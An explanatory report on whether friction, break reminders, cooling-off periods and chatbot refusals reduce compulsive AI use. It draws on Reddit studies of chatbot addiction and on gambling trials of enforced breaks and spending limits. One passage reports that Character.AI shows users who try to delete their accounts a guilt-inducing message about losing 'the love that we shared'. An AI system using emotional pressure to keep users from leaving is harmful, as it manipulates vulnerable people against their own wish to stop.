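# Friction, cooling-off periods and AI refusals as ways to reduce compulsive AI use

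## What is compulsive AI use, and why might an obstacle reduce it?

Compulsive AI use is use of an AI system, usually a chatbot, that a person repeatedly fails to limit even though they want to and it interferes with things such as sleep, coursework or time with other people. Chatbot companies have started to respond with reminders to take a break, time limits, lockouts and replies that decline part of a request, all measures that gambling operators and phone makers tried before them. These are all kinds of friction, which here means effort, delay or interruption deliberately added to an otherwise easy action. The hope is that people will do something less if it gets a bit harder, and that what they drop will mostly be the use they regret.

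That could be true of some users but not others, so it helps to define the problem precisely. People use "AI addiction" to mean at least three different things.

### Compulsion, dependence and overreliance

AI use is compulsive when a person repeatedly tries to stop and fails, whether or not they feel attached to the AI or get worse at anything because of it. In *The AI Genie Phenomenon and Three Types of AI Chatbot Addiction*, Shen, Huang and colleagues (2026) collected accounts of chatbot problems from the discussion site Reddit. One person could not stop using ChatGPT despite repeatedly deleting their account and chats.

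Emotional dependence means relying on a chatbot for comfort or company to the point of distress when it is unavailable. For example, when the companion app Replika lost its erotic role-play feature, users on a Reddit forum reacted with grief, anger and a sense of loss, according to the review *Problematic use of generative artificial intelligence chatbots*. Someone can react like that even if they use a chatbot for half an hour a day and have never tried to cut down.

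Overreliance means handing a task or judgement to an AI when doing it oneself, or checking the answer, would be better. Students are the usual example. *Addicted, attached, or just delegating?* (Dagnino, Fante and colleagues, 2026) cites evidence that students with AI tools answer more problems correctly but understand the concepts less well. Such a student may feel no urge to use the chatbot, and may not notice a problem until the exam.

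Hours of use do not distinguish these people. *Companionship-oriented conversational AI use and loneliness among community-dwelling older adults* notes that similar amounts of use can go with casual enjoyment, a little extra reassurance, or a chatbot becoming central to how someone copes with distress. One person can also have all three problems at once, which is partly why researchers keep conflating them.

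Studies of "problematic AI use" often don't measure the problem they set out to study. Dagnino and colleagues reviewed 37 of these studies and sorted them into three groups: compulsive or addictive use, cognitive overreliance, and emotional dependence. They then read the questionnaires to see which of the three each study had measured. Of six studies that set out to examine emotional dependence, only one used questions that mainly measured it. For overreliance, two of seven did. One questionnaire combined "I find it difficult to stop using ChatGPT" and "ChatGPT is like an intimate friend" into the same score, and a study of companion chatbots borrowed seven items from a scale for fast-food addiction. Most of the 37 studies were one-off surveys, more than half of them of students. Several of these surveys link "AI dependence" to depression, but it is hard to tell which kind of dependence they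 measured or whether it came before the depression.

Some researchers distinguish between the outcomes. For example, *How AI and Human Behaviors Shape Psychosocial Effects of Extended Chatbot Use* (Fang, Liu and colleagues, 2025) reports a four-week trial with 981 people that measured emotional dependence and problematic use separately.

### Does "AI addiction" exist?

Shen and colleagues make the most detailed case that AI use can be addictive, in a study presented at CHI 2026, a large conference on human–computer interaction. They gathered 794 posts and comments written between the release of ChatGPT and April 2025, and kept 334 entries from 14 forums in which people reported their own addictive use. Three coders compared these accounts with a standard checklist by the psychologist Mark Griffiths, which lists six components of addiction: the activity dominates a person's thoughts (salience),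 it interferes with the rest of life (conflict), attempts to cut down fail (relapse), stopping causes bad feelings (withdrawal), the person uses it to change their mood, and they need more and more of it (tolerance).

Five of the six symptoms appeared regularly. Among the 197 entries that mentioned any symptom, 109 described salience, 63 conflict, 45 relapse, 38 withdrawal and 28 mood change. One user kept trying to return to old hobbies but went back to the chatbot each time, reinstalled the app whenever they deleted it, and felt physical pain in the chest when doing anything else.

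Tolerance was the exception, as Shen and colleagues did not find people needing more and more hours to get the same effect. Instead, people had more conversations open at once and turned to chatbots for more kinds of task and comfort. The researchers suggest that this is how tolerance appears with chatbots, which may be true, though it means adjusting the checklist to fit the case. Neuroscience News' *Teens Struggle to Break Up with Their AI Chatbots* summarises another team's study of teenagers, which found all six components, including escalating use, in 318 posts.

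Shen and colleagues also found three patterns of use. In 125 entries, people lost themselves in fictional worlds and characters of their own making (Escapist Roleplay). In 86, they treated the chatbot as a friend or partner (Pseudosocial Companion). In only 13, they fell into endless question-and-answer sessions, which often felt productive at the time (Epistemic Rabbit Hole). The remaining third or so had no clear type. On their account, users in all three patterns can get exactly what they want, about anything, with almost no effort, which is the "AI Genie" of the paper's title.

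The most common way people tried to stop was to quit outright, often by deleting the app or account, which puts an obstacle in their own way. People reported that quitting outright helped in 13 entries and did not help in 15. Among the role-players, 18 of 19 entries about substitutes such as writing, drawing, gaming or other hobbies described them as helpful. Making real-life connections helped all four people with a chatbot companion who reported trying it, but none of the three role-players who did. These numbers are tiny, and the reported successes are self-selected, since someone who quit and never thought about it again has little reason to post.

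By contrast, Ciudad-Fernández, von Hammerstein and Billieux (2025), in *People are not becoming “AIholic”*, questioned whether "ChatGPT addiction" is a sound concept. According to Shen and colleagues, they object that there is too little evidence of people coming to harm or failing to function. A newer review by Onour Impram, Attila Szabo and co-authors, in the journal *Addictive Behaviors Reports*, reaches a similar conclusion. Dolan (2026) covered it for the psychology news site PsyPost on 2 December, in *Psychologists challenge a common assumption about how people get attached to AI*. The reviewers examined what 12 original studies of chatbots and physical robots had measured. They concluded that people do form meaningful bonds with these machines, but that the studies do not demonstrate either true attachment or a distinct behavioural addiction.

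Attachment and addiction have strict meanings here. In psychology, attachment involves wanting to stay close to someone, turning to them in distress, using them as a secure base from which to explore the world, and suffering when separated from them. Addiction requires something like losing control, neglecting other priorities, or continuing use despite real harm. Relying on a chatbot for reassurance is not enough by itself to count as addiction. One of the 12 studies surveyed students who used Replika and found that 90% felt moderate to high social support from it. This shows that they valued the app, but not that they were unable to stop using it.

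Dolan reports weaknesses in the review. The original search records did not survive, so the team had to verify each included study again, and they do not present the 12 as a complete set. Two had not been peer reviewed. More basically, the lack of a demonstration in 12 studies, some of them about robots, is poor evidence that there is nothing to find.

A bigger limitation of the Reddit evidence is that Shen and colleagues found posts by searching for words like "addiction", "hooked" and "obsession". Those posts can show in some detail that the experience exists, but not how common it is or whether a clinician would diagnose anything. Conflict with daily life, the symptom that critics most want to see, appears in 63 of 334 entries, under a fifth, though people do not list every consequence in a forum post. The same caution applies to *Understanding Risk and Dependency in AI Chatbot Use from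 User Discourse* (Zhu, Coifman and Jin, 2026), which used language models to sort posts from two forums, one of them r/ChatbotAddiction, and found that trouble with self-regulation was the largest category, at about 39%.

Researchers still seem divided over whether to treat compulsive chatbot use as an addiction. In *Are you addicted to your AI chatbot?*, a University of British Columbia news release, Dongwook Yoon, the senior author on the CHI paper, complains that some researchers deny a growing problem that is causing many harms. The same release says that AI addiction is not yet a clinical diagnosis. Treuer and Incze (2026), in *Chatbot relational dependence and psychosis risk*, also favour an addiction framework, but theirs is a viewpoint article proposing a way to think about the problem.

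Much of the dispute is over where to set the threshold for a diagnosis. Gaming disorder, which the World Health Organization does recognise, involves impaired control, rising priority over other activities and continued use despite harm, typically over 12 months. A forum post cannot show all of that, but nobody in the dispute denies that some people want to use chatbots less and fail. Friction might help people who cannot keep to their own limits, whether or not they have a diagnosis.

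### How many people?

There is no good count of compulsive users. The best-known figure for anything nearby comes from OpenAI's *Strengthening ChatGPT’s responses in sensitive conversations* (2025), which the company published on 27 October 2025. By its estimate, about 0.15% of ChatGPT's weekly users show possible signs of heightened emotional attachment to the chatbot, and such signs appear in roughly 0.03% of messages. That is roughly one weekly user in 670. (The same page has another 0.15%, for conversations with explicit signs of suicidal planning or intent, and the two are easy to mix up.)

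The estimate concerns emotional dependence, or something close to it. It doesn't cover the student who delegates every essay or the person who asks idle questions until 3 am. OpenAI also warns that such conversations are hard to detect, that its figures may change materially, and that it has to accept some false alarms to catch enough real cases. If the detection system wrongly flagged one ordinary user in a thousand, those false alarms alone would produce a figure of 0.1%, two-thirds of the published number. The system could also miss people who are badly dependent but never write anything that reveals it.

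Other methods give very different answers. *A scoping review on the mental health harms of LLM-based chatbots* includes a survey of 1,000 chatbot users in which the researchers' own questionnaire classified 76% as lightly to moderately dependent. *When the market asks no price* describes an experiment by Kirk and colleagues in which 23.4% of participants came to want the chatbot more while liking it less. This second measure is arguably the closest to compulsion because it separates wanting from liking, but participants in an experiment are not a sample of the public. Any percentage of "AI addicts" should therefore come with an explanation of how they were counted.

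### What an obstacle might do

There are a few ways in which friction could help, and they call for different designs.

An obstacle might break a habit. People often take out their phone and open an app without deciding to, and the user who kept drifting from old hobbies back to the chatbot may have been doing the same. Even a slight obstacle, such as an extra screen, can make people decide whether to continue, and some will then choose to do something else.

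An obstacle might give an urge time to pass. This is the idea behind a cooling-off period, during which a person cannot continue. One user in the study by Shen and colleagues reinstalled a favourite chatbot app at the doctor's, used it for the 25 minutes they spent in the waiting room, felt guilty and sick, and uninstalled it. A half-hour delay on new installations would have outlasted the wait, but the person might still have gone back to the app at home that evening.

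Alternatively, an obstacle might simply make chatbots harder to use. If chatbots hook people partly because they provide anything for almost no effort, then adding effort would make them less appealing. The effort has to come immediately, though, for a reason that takes some arithmetic to explain.

### A worked example

Economists use the term present bias for the tendency to give extra weight to what happens now over everything later. In an invented example with arbitrary units, an evening session with a chatbot gives the user 10 units of benefit while it lasts and causes 15 units of harm the next day through tiredness and unfinished work. Suppose the user counts anything that happens later at half its value.

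At 11 pm the pleasure is immediate and counts in full, while the cost comes later and is halved. The session seems worth 10 − 0.5 × 15 = 2.5, so the person opens the app. At breakfast, the pleasure and cost of that evening's session are both in the future, so both are halved. The session then seems worth 0.5 × (10 − 15) = −2.5, and the person would rather skip it. The person has learned nothing new by 11 pm and was right about the consequences both times. Their preference changes only because the pleasure has become immediate.

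More generally, suppose a session has an immediate benefit b and a later cost c, and the person gives later consequences a weight of β. They use the chatbot whenever b is greater than βc, but wish in advance that they wouldn't whenever b is less than c. So they act against their earlier wish when b is between βc and c. If c is 15 and β is one half, this happens in any session with a benefit between 7.5 and 15.

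Now add a hassle of 3, felt immediately. The evening session is then worth 10 − 7.5 − 3 = −0.5 to the person, who goes to bed instead. Urgent help with a job application might have a benefit of 20 and a later downside of 4, which counts half as much now. That use is worth 20 − 2 − 3 = 15, so it goes ahead. Friction is more attractive than a ban because, in principle, one small obstacle can stop the regretted session and barely affect the valuable one. In this example, any hassle between 2.5 and 18 would stop the evening session but not the job application help.

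Small changes can reverse this result. If the person has clicked through the obstacle forty times and the hassle now feels like 2, the sum is 10 − 7.5 − 2 = 0.5 and the session goes ahead. This weakening of a response through repetition is called habituation. Or suppose the hassle stays at 3, but downloading a rival chatbot is a hassle of only 1. The session is then worth 1.5, and the person has it there instead. A workaround is any way of getting the same thing despite the restriction, including switching to another provider, and the calculation should always use the hassle of the easiest one.

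On a worse night, a session might have a benefit of 14 and a later harm of 20. Planning ahead, the person is more opposed to this session than to the ordinary one (−3 against −2.5). In the moment, however, the later harm counts as only 10, so the session is worth 14 − 10 = 4, and a hassle of 3 does not stop it. A fixed amount of friction therefore blocks mild lapses first and lets the strongest urges through, which is a problem if the strongest urges do most of the damage. Friction can also stop harmless use. A session worth 2 with no later harm falls to −1, so the person skips it and is slightly worse off.

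In this model, a cooling-off period works differently from a hassle. During the wait, both the pleasure and the cost are in the future, so the person sees the session as they did at breakfast and would decline it. When the wait ends, the pleasure is available immediately and the sum is 2.5 again, unless the urge has faded. If the session's appeal had dropped from 10 to 6, the sum would be 6 − 7.5 = −1.5 and the person would stay away. A waiting period therefore works only if the urge fades enough before it ends, or if people can make a decision during the wait that still binds them afterwards.

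This reasoning assumes that the user agrees the next morning that the session was a bad idea. Many compulsive users do, but a lonely person with a chatbot companion may not. They may want the conversation tonight and want it just as much when planning the week. In that case, their immediate and longer-term wishes don't conflict, and an obstacle just makes comfort harder to get. A student who overrelies on AI is a different case. If they don't believe they learned less by not writing an essay themselves, they give that later harm no weight, and they lack information more than self-control.

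An obstacle might interrupt a session, lower total use, reduce emotional dependence or prevent harm, and success on one of these measures does not guarantee success on the others. If the person in the example closes the app at 11 pm but reopens it at 7 am and makes up the time, they have paused without reducing their total use. Their total use could fall by a third and leave them just as emotionally dependent, still as distressed the next time the service goes down. Cutting their hours might even harm a user who loses the one conversation that was getting them through a bad month. Claims of success tend to be about pauses because these are easy to measure and companies can count them in their own logs.

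### Sorting the tools

The measures that companies, regulators and users have come up with differ mainly in who chose the restriction, what triggers it, and how hard it is to get past.

It matters whether people choose a restriction themselves or have it imposed on them. Someone who knows at breakfast how they will behave at 11 pm has a reason to limit their use in advance, and a restriction chosen this way is called a commitment device. An imposed restriction reaches people who would never have chosen one, including those who need it most, but it risks reactance, the urge to resist or do the opposite when one's freedom feels restricted.

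What triggers an obstacle determines which use it affects. Time and spending are easy to measure, but they don't show what the person is using the AI for. A trigger based on the content of a conversation could in theory identify the use that people regret, if the system interprets the conversation correctly.

Difficulty is the hassle from the example. It ranges from a single tap to a lockout, a block that the user cannot dismiss or can lift only with effort.

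| Tool | Who chose it | What triggers it | How hard it is to pass |
|---|---|---|---|
| Break reminder (a dismissible message suggesting a pause) | The company | Length of the session | One tap |
| Deleting the app | The user | The user's own decision | A few minutes to reinstall |
| Daily time limit on a phone | The user, or a parent | Minutes used that day | Anything from a tap to a passcode that someone else holds |
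| Enforced break in online gambling | A regulator or the operator | Time or money spent | The player has to wait, or play elsewhere |
| Self-exclusion (a gambler asks one or more operators to bar them for a set time) | The gambler | The gambler's request | Very hard with those operators until the term ends; others may still be open |
| Refusal by a chatbot | The company | What the user asks for | Rewording the request, or another chatbot |

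Friction can also make it harder to stop using an AI. Shen and colleagues describe a message that Character.AI, a role-play and companion service, displays when a user tries to delete their account. It warns that the user will lose, among other things, "the love that we shared". The company chose this obstacle, which makes users feel a pang of guilt when they try to leave.

A refusal here means a reply in which an AI declines some or all of what the user asked in order to limit reliance, rather than to block dangerous content. Redirection is a gentler approach in which the AI still engages but points the user to other people, other help or their own effort. OpenAI gives an example on the page with the 0.15% figure. A user says they like talking to AI more than to real people, and the model thanks them, adds that they deserve connection with others too, and asks what makes these conversations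 feel easier. OpenAI also uses reminders to take a break during long sessions, which would reach different people. Someone who makes that remark in the first minute gets the redirection and no reminder, while someone five hours into a fantasy story, whose individual messages raise no concern about attachment, gets only the reminder and can dismiss it.

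## Do enforced breaks make gamblers stop?

An enforced break in gambling locks a player out for between 90 seconds and an hour after a long session or a burst of spending. Studies of tens of thousands of people betting their own money found that players stay away longer after a long break than after a short one. However, most return the same day, and none of the studies shows them gambling less over the following weeks.

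Supporters of breaks argue that hours of uninterrupted play can put gamblers into a trance-like state, which researchers call dissociation, where they lose track of time and money. A break might end that state and give them a chance to think. Critics reply that people want to continue an activity more when it is interrupted.

### The Norsk Tipping experiment

The largest test took place at Norsk Tipping, the Norwegian government's gambling operator. In early 2020, its website already made players stop for 90 seconds after about an hour of gambling without a pause, and showed them a message with a countdown. Between 17 April and 21 May 2020, researchers randomly varied the length of this break.

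Two papers report the results. *The Effect of Mandatory Play Breaks on Subsequent Gambling Behavior* (Hopfgartner, Auer and colleagues, 2021) looked at what happened straight after 156,989 breaks taken by 21,129 players. *Cooling Off and the Effects of Mandatory Breaks in Online Gambling* (Hopfgartner, Auer and colleagues, 2023) added the weeks before and after the trial. Of the 23,234 players who had at least one break between mid-March and the end of July, its main analysis covers the 12,510 who had a break both before and during the trial, since there was no earlier behaviour to compare with for the others.

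About 60% of players were left on the old 90-second break, partly because of worries about customer satisfaction. The others got a break of 90 seconds, 5 minutes or 15 minutes, and their message included a logout button. Some of them also saw how much they had bet, won and lost that day, which made no clear difference. Players couldn't get around the break by opening the site on another device.

The main outcome was "time to next session", the number of minutes between the end of the forced break and the player's next bet. The researchers also compared the amount bet in the hour before the break with the amount bet in the hour after play resumed. The table gives the 2021 results for the groups that did not see their wins and losses.

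| Break after an hour of play | Quickest quarter were back within | Half were back within | Slowest quarter stayed away at least | Median change in amount bet |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 90 seconds, no logout button | 0.1 min | 0.5 min | 2.2 min | −20.4% |
| 90 seconds | 0.1 min | 0.6 min | 3.0 min | −19.2% |
| 5 minutes | 0.4 min | 1.6 min | 9.1 min | −19.1% |
| 15 minutes | 1.2 min | 6.5 min | 39.9 min | −17.3% |

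A 15-minute break ended some sessions, or at least interrupted them for a long time. But after half of these breaks, players bet again within six and a half minutes of being allowed to.

### What does a 1,863% increase mean?

The 2023 paper reports much larger numbers. Hopfgartner and colleagues split players by how quickly they had gone back to betting after the old 90-second breaks, before the trial began. The "hurried" half typically waited about ten seconds, and the "unhurried" half 84 seconds. With 5-minute breaks, the time to the next session rose by 368% for hurried players and 241% for unhurried ones. With 15-minute breaks, it rose by 1,863% and 966%.

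These times exclude the break itself. The 2021 paper measures them from the end of the break, and the typical waits before the trial were both under 90 seconds, which would be impossible if the 90-second break counted. Including the break would make the result almost meaningless, because replacing 90 seconds with 15 minutes is a 900% increase regardless of what the player does.

A rise of 1,863% multiplies ten seconds by 19.63, giving about 3 minutes 20 seconds. For unhurried players, 84 seconds multiplied by 10.66 is about 15 minutes. These conversions are rough, because the researchers estimated the percentages on a logarithmic scale and adjusted them for changes in the control group, but they give a fair idea of the effect's size. A typical hurried player sat out the 15-minute break and then waited about three more minutes.

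Hopfgartner and colleagues describe the effect as stronger for hurried players, which is true in percentage terms. But hurried players added only about three minutes to their usual wait, while unhurried players added more than 13. The researchers suspect that hurried players are more likely to have a gambling problem. If so, the break added less time for the players who needed it more, as one would expect if a fixed obstacle stops mild urges more easily than strong ones. However, hurry is a crude sign of a problem. Hurried players had bet less in the hour before a break (a median of 935 kroner against 1,165), although their individual bets were larger and they had slightly more enforced breaks.

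Longer breaks still had a real effect, because players waited longer to return after they ended. If long breaks had only replaced pauses that people would have taken anyway, that wait would have shrunk. For example, a player who was already going to spend ten minutes making tea would return eight and a half minutes after a 90-second break ended, but could return as soon as a 15-minute break ended. One likely reason for the longer wait is that few people will watch a countdown for 15 minutes, so they do something else and some of them get absorbed in it. That would be useful even if their urge to gamble hadn't faded at all.

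The logout button seems to have helped a little. In the 2021 analysis it lengthened the wait by 24%, or about seven seconds on a typical wait of half a minute. Players who clicked it generally stayed away longest, and more players clicked it when the break was longer. But most people who log out have already decided to stop, so the length of their absence is weak evidence of the button's effect. The 24% is better evidence because players were shown the button at random.

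### Did players bet less afterwards?

Some summaries credit the breaks with reducing stakes. In IAGR's *Research review*, a briefing for gambling regulators, the research organisation Greo notes that people bet less in the hour after breaks of all three lengths, and suggests that breaks "may help people reduce excessive wagering".

Gamblers bet less after the breaks, but the trial gives no reason to think the breaks were the cause. Betting fell by about 20% in every group, including the players who kept the old break, and it fell least after the plain 15-minute break. Hopfgartner and colleagues found that the length of the break made no reliable difference to the amount bet. They suggest that the general fall was regression to the mean, the tendency of extreme events to be followed by more ordinary ones. A break comes after an unusually intense hour of gambling, so the next hour is likely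 to be less intense with or without a break. Every group had some kind of break, so the trial can't show whether taking a break reduces stakes.

Neither paper compares how much the groups gambled or lost over the whole month, which a worried player or regulator would most want to know. Some people's totals may not have changed, because Norsk Tipping capped monthly losses. The number of breaks declined through late April, then jumped on 1 May. The researchers explain that heavy players often use up their allowance early in the month and return when it resets. For someone who reaches the cap every month, breaks might only change the date they reach it.

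### After the long breaks ended

After the trial, everyone went back to 90-second breaks, and most of the difference between the groups disappeared. Players returned to their old behaviour because the long break had been removed, not because they had got used to it.

The exceptions were players who had sat through more than nine 15-minute breaks. Afterwards, they still waited longer before their next session, by 66% if they were hurried and 60% if they were unhurried. Based on typical waits before the trial, that would be an increase from ten seconds to 17 for hurried players, and from 84 seconds to about two and a quarter minutes for unhurried ones. Hopfgartner and colleagues suggest that a month was too short for most people to form a new habit, as half of the players had fewer than six breaks. Perhaps a permanent 15-minute break would do more. But players only reached ten breaks by repeatedly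 gambling for an hour at a time, so this group consists of heavy players whom the long break had not deterred.

About 97% of players in every group placed at least one bet after the trial, so hardly anyone gave up gambling with the operator. The researchers take this as a sign that customers accept longer breaks, which should reassure operators worried about losing business.

It also doesn't rule out workarounds. A player could have spent the 15 minutes gambling on a rival site and then returned, and Norsk Tipping's records would not distinguish this from a rest. In a conference presentation, *How Norsk Tipping prevents problem gambling among online casino players*, the operator put its own share of the Norwegian online casino market at roughly 60%, so players had other sites to use.

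### Does a break cool the craving or sharpen it?

The best-known evidence against breaks comes from a laboratory experiment in which participants could not choose to stop playing. In *Breaks in Play*, Blaszczynski, Cowley and colleagues (2015) had 141 university students play computerised blackjack for 15 minutes, then randomly assigned them to no break, a 3-minute break or an 8-minute break. Those given a break spent it reading about Leonardo da Vinci. All the students then rated their craving to continue playing from 0 to 100.

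Craving averaged 38.8 after the 8-minute break and 30.1 after the 3-minute one, and was lowest with no break. The students' irritation at the interruption accounted for much of the difference. Breaks didn't reduce dissociation either, which weakens the main argument for them. Blaszczynski and colleagues also point to the phone game Candy Crush, which suspends play for several minutes when players run out of lives and sells extra lives to those who don't want to wait. That would make little commercial sense if pauses reliably reduced the urge to play.

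But the participants were students without a gambling habit, and they weren't betting their own money, although the two highest scorers won $40 each. Fifteen minutes of blackjack may be too short to put players in a trance that a break could interrupt. Some of the students who most wanted to resume didn't find the game especially enjoyable, and the researchers acknowledge that boredom could explain the craving. The effect may also have been brief, since after another 15 minutes of play, students who had taken a break were no keener to continue than those who hadn't.

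A study of real players appears to support the same conclusion. *The effects of a mandatory play break on subsequent gambling* (Auer, Hopfgartner and Griffiths, 2019) examined 218,523 sessions by 7,190 people on Norsk Tipping's video lottery terminals, which resemble slot machines. These machines also forced a 90-second break after an hour. The break had no significant effect on how much players staked in their next session or how long that session lasted, and players who had a break spent more over the next 24 hours.

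Every session that reached an hour triggered the break, so the researchers had to compare these sessions with similar ones that players had ended themselves shortly before the hour. You would expect players who were still gambling at the hour to gamble more that week, even without a break. Auer and colleagues attribute the extra spending to heavier gamblers triggering more breaks. Some later papers, including the two on the Norsk Tipping trial, cite this study as evidence of higher stakes or longer sessions after a break, but its abstract reports no significant effect on either.

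Two smaller experiments suggest that a break can change how people feel or play without making them stop. In *Effect of within-session breaks in play on responsible gambling behaviour*, Parke and colleagues (2019) tested a 3-minute break on 74 regular machine gamblers, who played a card game in a laboratory. After the break, players took longer over each bet during a losing run but did not stop any sooner. Interruptions that required players to do something slowed them more than a passive wait, so what a player does during a break may matter as much as how long it lasts. Kiyak and colleagues (2023) tested a related idea on 50 people by interrupting an online slot game with small digital tasks that demand attention.

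*Do breaks in online gambling affect neuropsychological arousal?* (Schwarzkopf, Bickl and colleagues, 2024) measured skin conductance and skin temperature in 28 people in Germany as they played a simulated slot game, with a 5-minute break after 20 minutes. The wristband's software detected emotional arousal in 8.8% of readings in the two minutes before the break and 10.3% in the two minutes after it. This small rise brought arousal closer to its level at the start of the game (11.5%), perhaps because the break made the game feel slightly fresh again. All 28 people went on playing, but the instructions called for at least five more minutes. None had a gambling problem, and there was no group without a break. The study was a pilot for a randomised trial, and it mainly shows that a pause doesn't automatically calm people down.

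The Norsk Tipping trial didn't measure craving. If long breaks had increased it much, though, players should have rushed back or bet more when they returned, and on average they did neither. This is better evidence of what real gamblers do than the students' ratings, but it doesn't show that the urge had faded. The average also combines very different people. After a quarter of the 15-minute breaks, the player was betting again within 1.2 minutes, and some of those players may have spent the whole break wanting to get back. Others had found something else to do. A break could easily calm one person and frustrate another, and nobody has measured craving and behaviour together in gamblers using their own accounts.

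### An hour's break after ten deposits

A much longer break, triggered by spending instead of time, had a larger effect on the day it was imposed. *The Effect of a Mandatory Play Break on Subsequent Gambling Behavior* (Auer and Griffiths, 2022) studied British customers of the online casino operator Skillonnet. From 20 August 2021, anyone who deposited money ten times in one day could not play or deposit again for an hour. The researchers compared the 27 days before the change with the 27 days after it, covering 2,994 occasions when one of 2,021 players reached ten deposits.

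Among gamblers who reached ten deposits, the share who made another the same day fell from 73% before the change to 32% after it. The share who placed another bet that day fell from 99.9% to 55%.

The study wasn't randomised, but such a sudden drop is hard to explain without the break. The size of the drop is a less reliable measure of the break's effect, because the "day" ended at midnight. A player who made a tenth deposit at 11.15 pm could not bet again that day. Auer and Griffiths note that players whose break began between 1 and 5 am tended to be more likely to deposit again before the next midnight. This was probably because they had most of the day left.

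The next day, slightly more players placed a bet than before the change (71% against 66%), while the share making a deposit was almost the same (59% against 58%). The rise in betting might be due to delayed craving or to leftover money. The lockout began as soon as players made their tenth deposit, so they had just deposited money they could not yet use. Someone who went to bed instead of waiting could have bet that money the following day without depositing any more.

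Auer and Griffiths took players who had reached ten deposits in the first week of each period and looked at them again in the last week. Their deposits, bets and session lengths were similar with and without the break. The hour-long lockout probably stopped some people from spending more that night, which could matter a great deal to someone having a disastrous session, but it didn't measurably change how they gambled a few weeks later.

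The paper contradicts itself on whether the break drove customers away. In the discussion, Auer and Griffiths conclude that the break reduced loyalty, with 41.2% of players still active at the end, against 48.9% without it. Their results section reverses these percentages, reporting that 163 of 333 players were still active with the break and 124 of 301 without it. Those counts give 48.9% and 41.2%, so the mistake appears to be in the discussion. If so, players were more likely to remain customers with the break than without it.

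### Who did the research, and what Norway did with it

Most of this evidence comes from a small group with close links to the industry. Michael Auer and Mark Griffiths co-wrote all four papers based on operators' records. Auer worked for neccton, a company that makes player-protection software for gambling operators. Griffiths, whose addiction checklist Shen and colleagues applied to Reddit posts, is an academic psychologist, but he wrote *Responsible gambling initiatives and preliminary evaluation of the ABB Code of Conduct* (2014) for the Association of British Bookmakers. He had also recommended a break of at least five minutes after an hour's play years before he helped to test one.

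The German pilot also has possible conflicts of interest. One of its authors runs the company that owns the wristband and its software, and the state of Bavaria, which sells gambling, funded the pilot.

None of this makes the findings wrong, and the researchers did publish the disappointing ones, such as the lack of any lasting effect, but it does affect which questions get answered. Operators chose to share these records, and the Norsk Tipping data are not public, so outsiders can't check whether the 15-minute group lost less money over the month. Norsk Tipping could probably work that out from its existing records.

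Independent reviews add little so far. *Gambling Harm-Minimisation Tools and Their Impact on Gambling Behaviour*, a 2024 review, found only four studies of forced breaks, which did not include the Norsk Tipping trial. A German review of 42 publications, summarised in the University of Bremen's *Online Gambling*, made recommendations on eight kinds of player protection, but enforced breaks were not one of them. It favoured player bans and binding financial limits.

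Norsk Tipping adopted the 15-minute break for its casino, bingo and other riskier online games. Greo dates the change to 2021. The operator brought in other restrictions at the same time, so a later fall in problem gambling would not show that the break had worked. According to Norsk Tipping's *Ekstra ansvarlighetstiltak forlenges*, it also cut the monthly limit for these games from 10,000 to 7,500 kroner, halved the daily limit to 2,000 kroner, and stopped direct marketing to customers aged 18 to 25.

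Players could also keep playing through the longer break. In June 2026, Norway's gambling regulator ordered Norsk Tipping to correct how its system recognised a pause. According to Lotteritilsynet's *Vedtak med palegg om retting og tvangsmulkt NORSK TIPPING AS* (2026), if a player put in no new money and played only bonus rounds for at least 15 minutes, the system counted that time as a break and let the player continue for another hour. In some of these games, which Norsk Tipping has since withdrawn, players could even bet and lose their bonus winnings during the supposed pause. The regulator interpreted the rule as requiring a real break from all gambling, including bonus rounds.

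## Do spending limits and self-exclusion in gambling hold?

A spending limit blocks further deposits or losses for the rest of a day, week or month, and self-exclusion shuts a gambler out for a week to several years. Both last much longer than an enforced break, and gamblers usually have to ask for them. Researchers have found ways to get more people to set limits, but in randomised trials this hasn't measurably reduced how much they gamble. People who exclude themselves tend to report fewer gambling problems afterwards, though many sign up when those problems are at their worst, and some would have improved anyway.

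### Three kinds of limit

A voluntary limit applies only to gamblers who set one in their account settings. They choose an amount and a period, such as €50 a week, and the operator refuses any deposit that would take them over that amount until the week ends.

With a mandatory limit, people must choose a figure before they can play, but someone who doesn't want a limit can pick one they will never reach. Gamblers have no say in a fixed cap, which is the same for every customer or for every customer of a certain age. Some operators combine the two and let players choose any figure up to a maximum.

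A limit's effect also depends on what the operator counts. A deposit limit applies only to money going into the account, so a gambler who won €5,000 last month and left it there can lose it all this month without making a deposit. A loss limit applies to stakes minus winnings, so it would stop them once their losses reached the limit.

Operators commonly let people lower a limit at once but make them wait to raise it. At Paf, a publicly governed operator from the Åland Islands in Finland, the wait was seven days. This cooling-off period applies only to people trying to undo an earlier decision. Suppose someone with a €50 limit has lost it by Tuesday night and wants to deposit another €200. Without the wait, they could raise the limit and carry on, which would make the original limit almost pointless. Because the wait makes a higher limit come too late for tonight's bet, they have to decide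 while the pleasure is still some way off, as the chatbot user did at breakfast. A wait to lower the limit would only hinder someone who has just decided to cut down.

At Paf, a higher limit took effect seven days after the request, so an increase requested during a losing streak could still harm the gambler a week later. Operators could fix this by asking gamblers to confirm the increase at the end of the wait.

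### Can prompts get people to set a limit?

Few gamblers set a voluntary limit without encouragement, partly because the tools can be hard to find. The Behavioural Insights Team's *Can behavioural insights be used to reduce risky play in online environments?* (2018), commissioned by the charity GambleAware, describes two randomised trials of ways to address this.

The first trial covered 12,711 customers of Sky Betting and Gaming whom the company's software had flagged as at risk. Some got the usual email about safer gambling, and others got versions that took them closer to the tools for limits, short breaks and self-exclusion. Those versions raised uptake of the tools by 1.6 percentage points, from roughly 7%. The second trial covered 7,564 flagged customers of bet365, who saw a pop-up message when they logged in. A direct link to the relevant tool raised uptake by 5.3 points, also from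 about 7%. Telling people that they gambled more than most customers made no difference in either trial.

Neither trial found any effect on deposits, losses, logins or time spent gambling. However, the team aimed to change uptake, and warned that the samples were too small for firm conclusions about gambling itself.

A later trial, the Behavioural Insights Team's *Safer gambling tools* (2021), tested ways to make the limits themselves more effective. Between August and September 2020, bet365 invited 23,592 customers who had no deposit limit to set one, using up to three pop-ups and in some cases an email. A third of them saw the normal limit-setting page. Another third were also asked to write down the advice they would give someone else setting a limit, and the rest were asked to pick a reason for setting their own, such as sticking to a budget. Customers who wrote advice or picked a reason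 were later sent it by text message.

These additions were meant to be commitment devices, but they reduced the share of customers who set a limit, from 4.4% on the normal page to 3.6% among those asked for advice and 2.9% among those asked for a reason. Customers could have ignored the extra text and choices. The researchers suggest that the additions created friction, or that thinking about why they needed a limit made people uncomfortable. Friction seems to reduce the use of protective tools much as it reduces betting.

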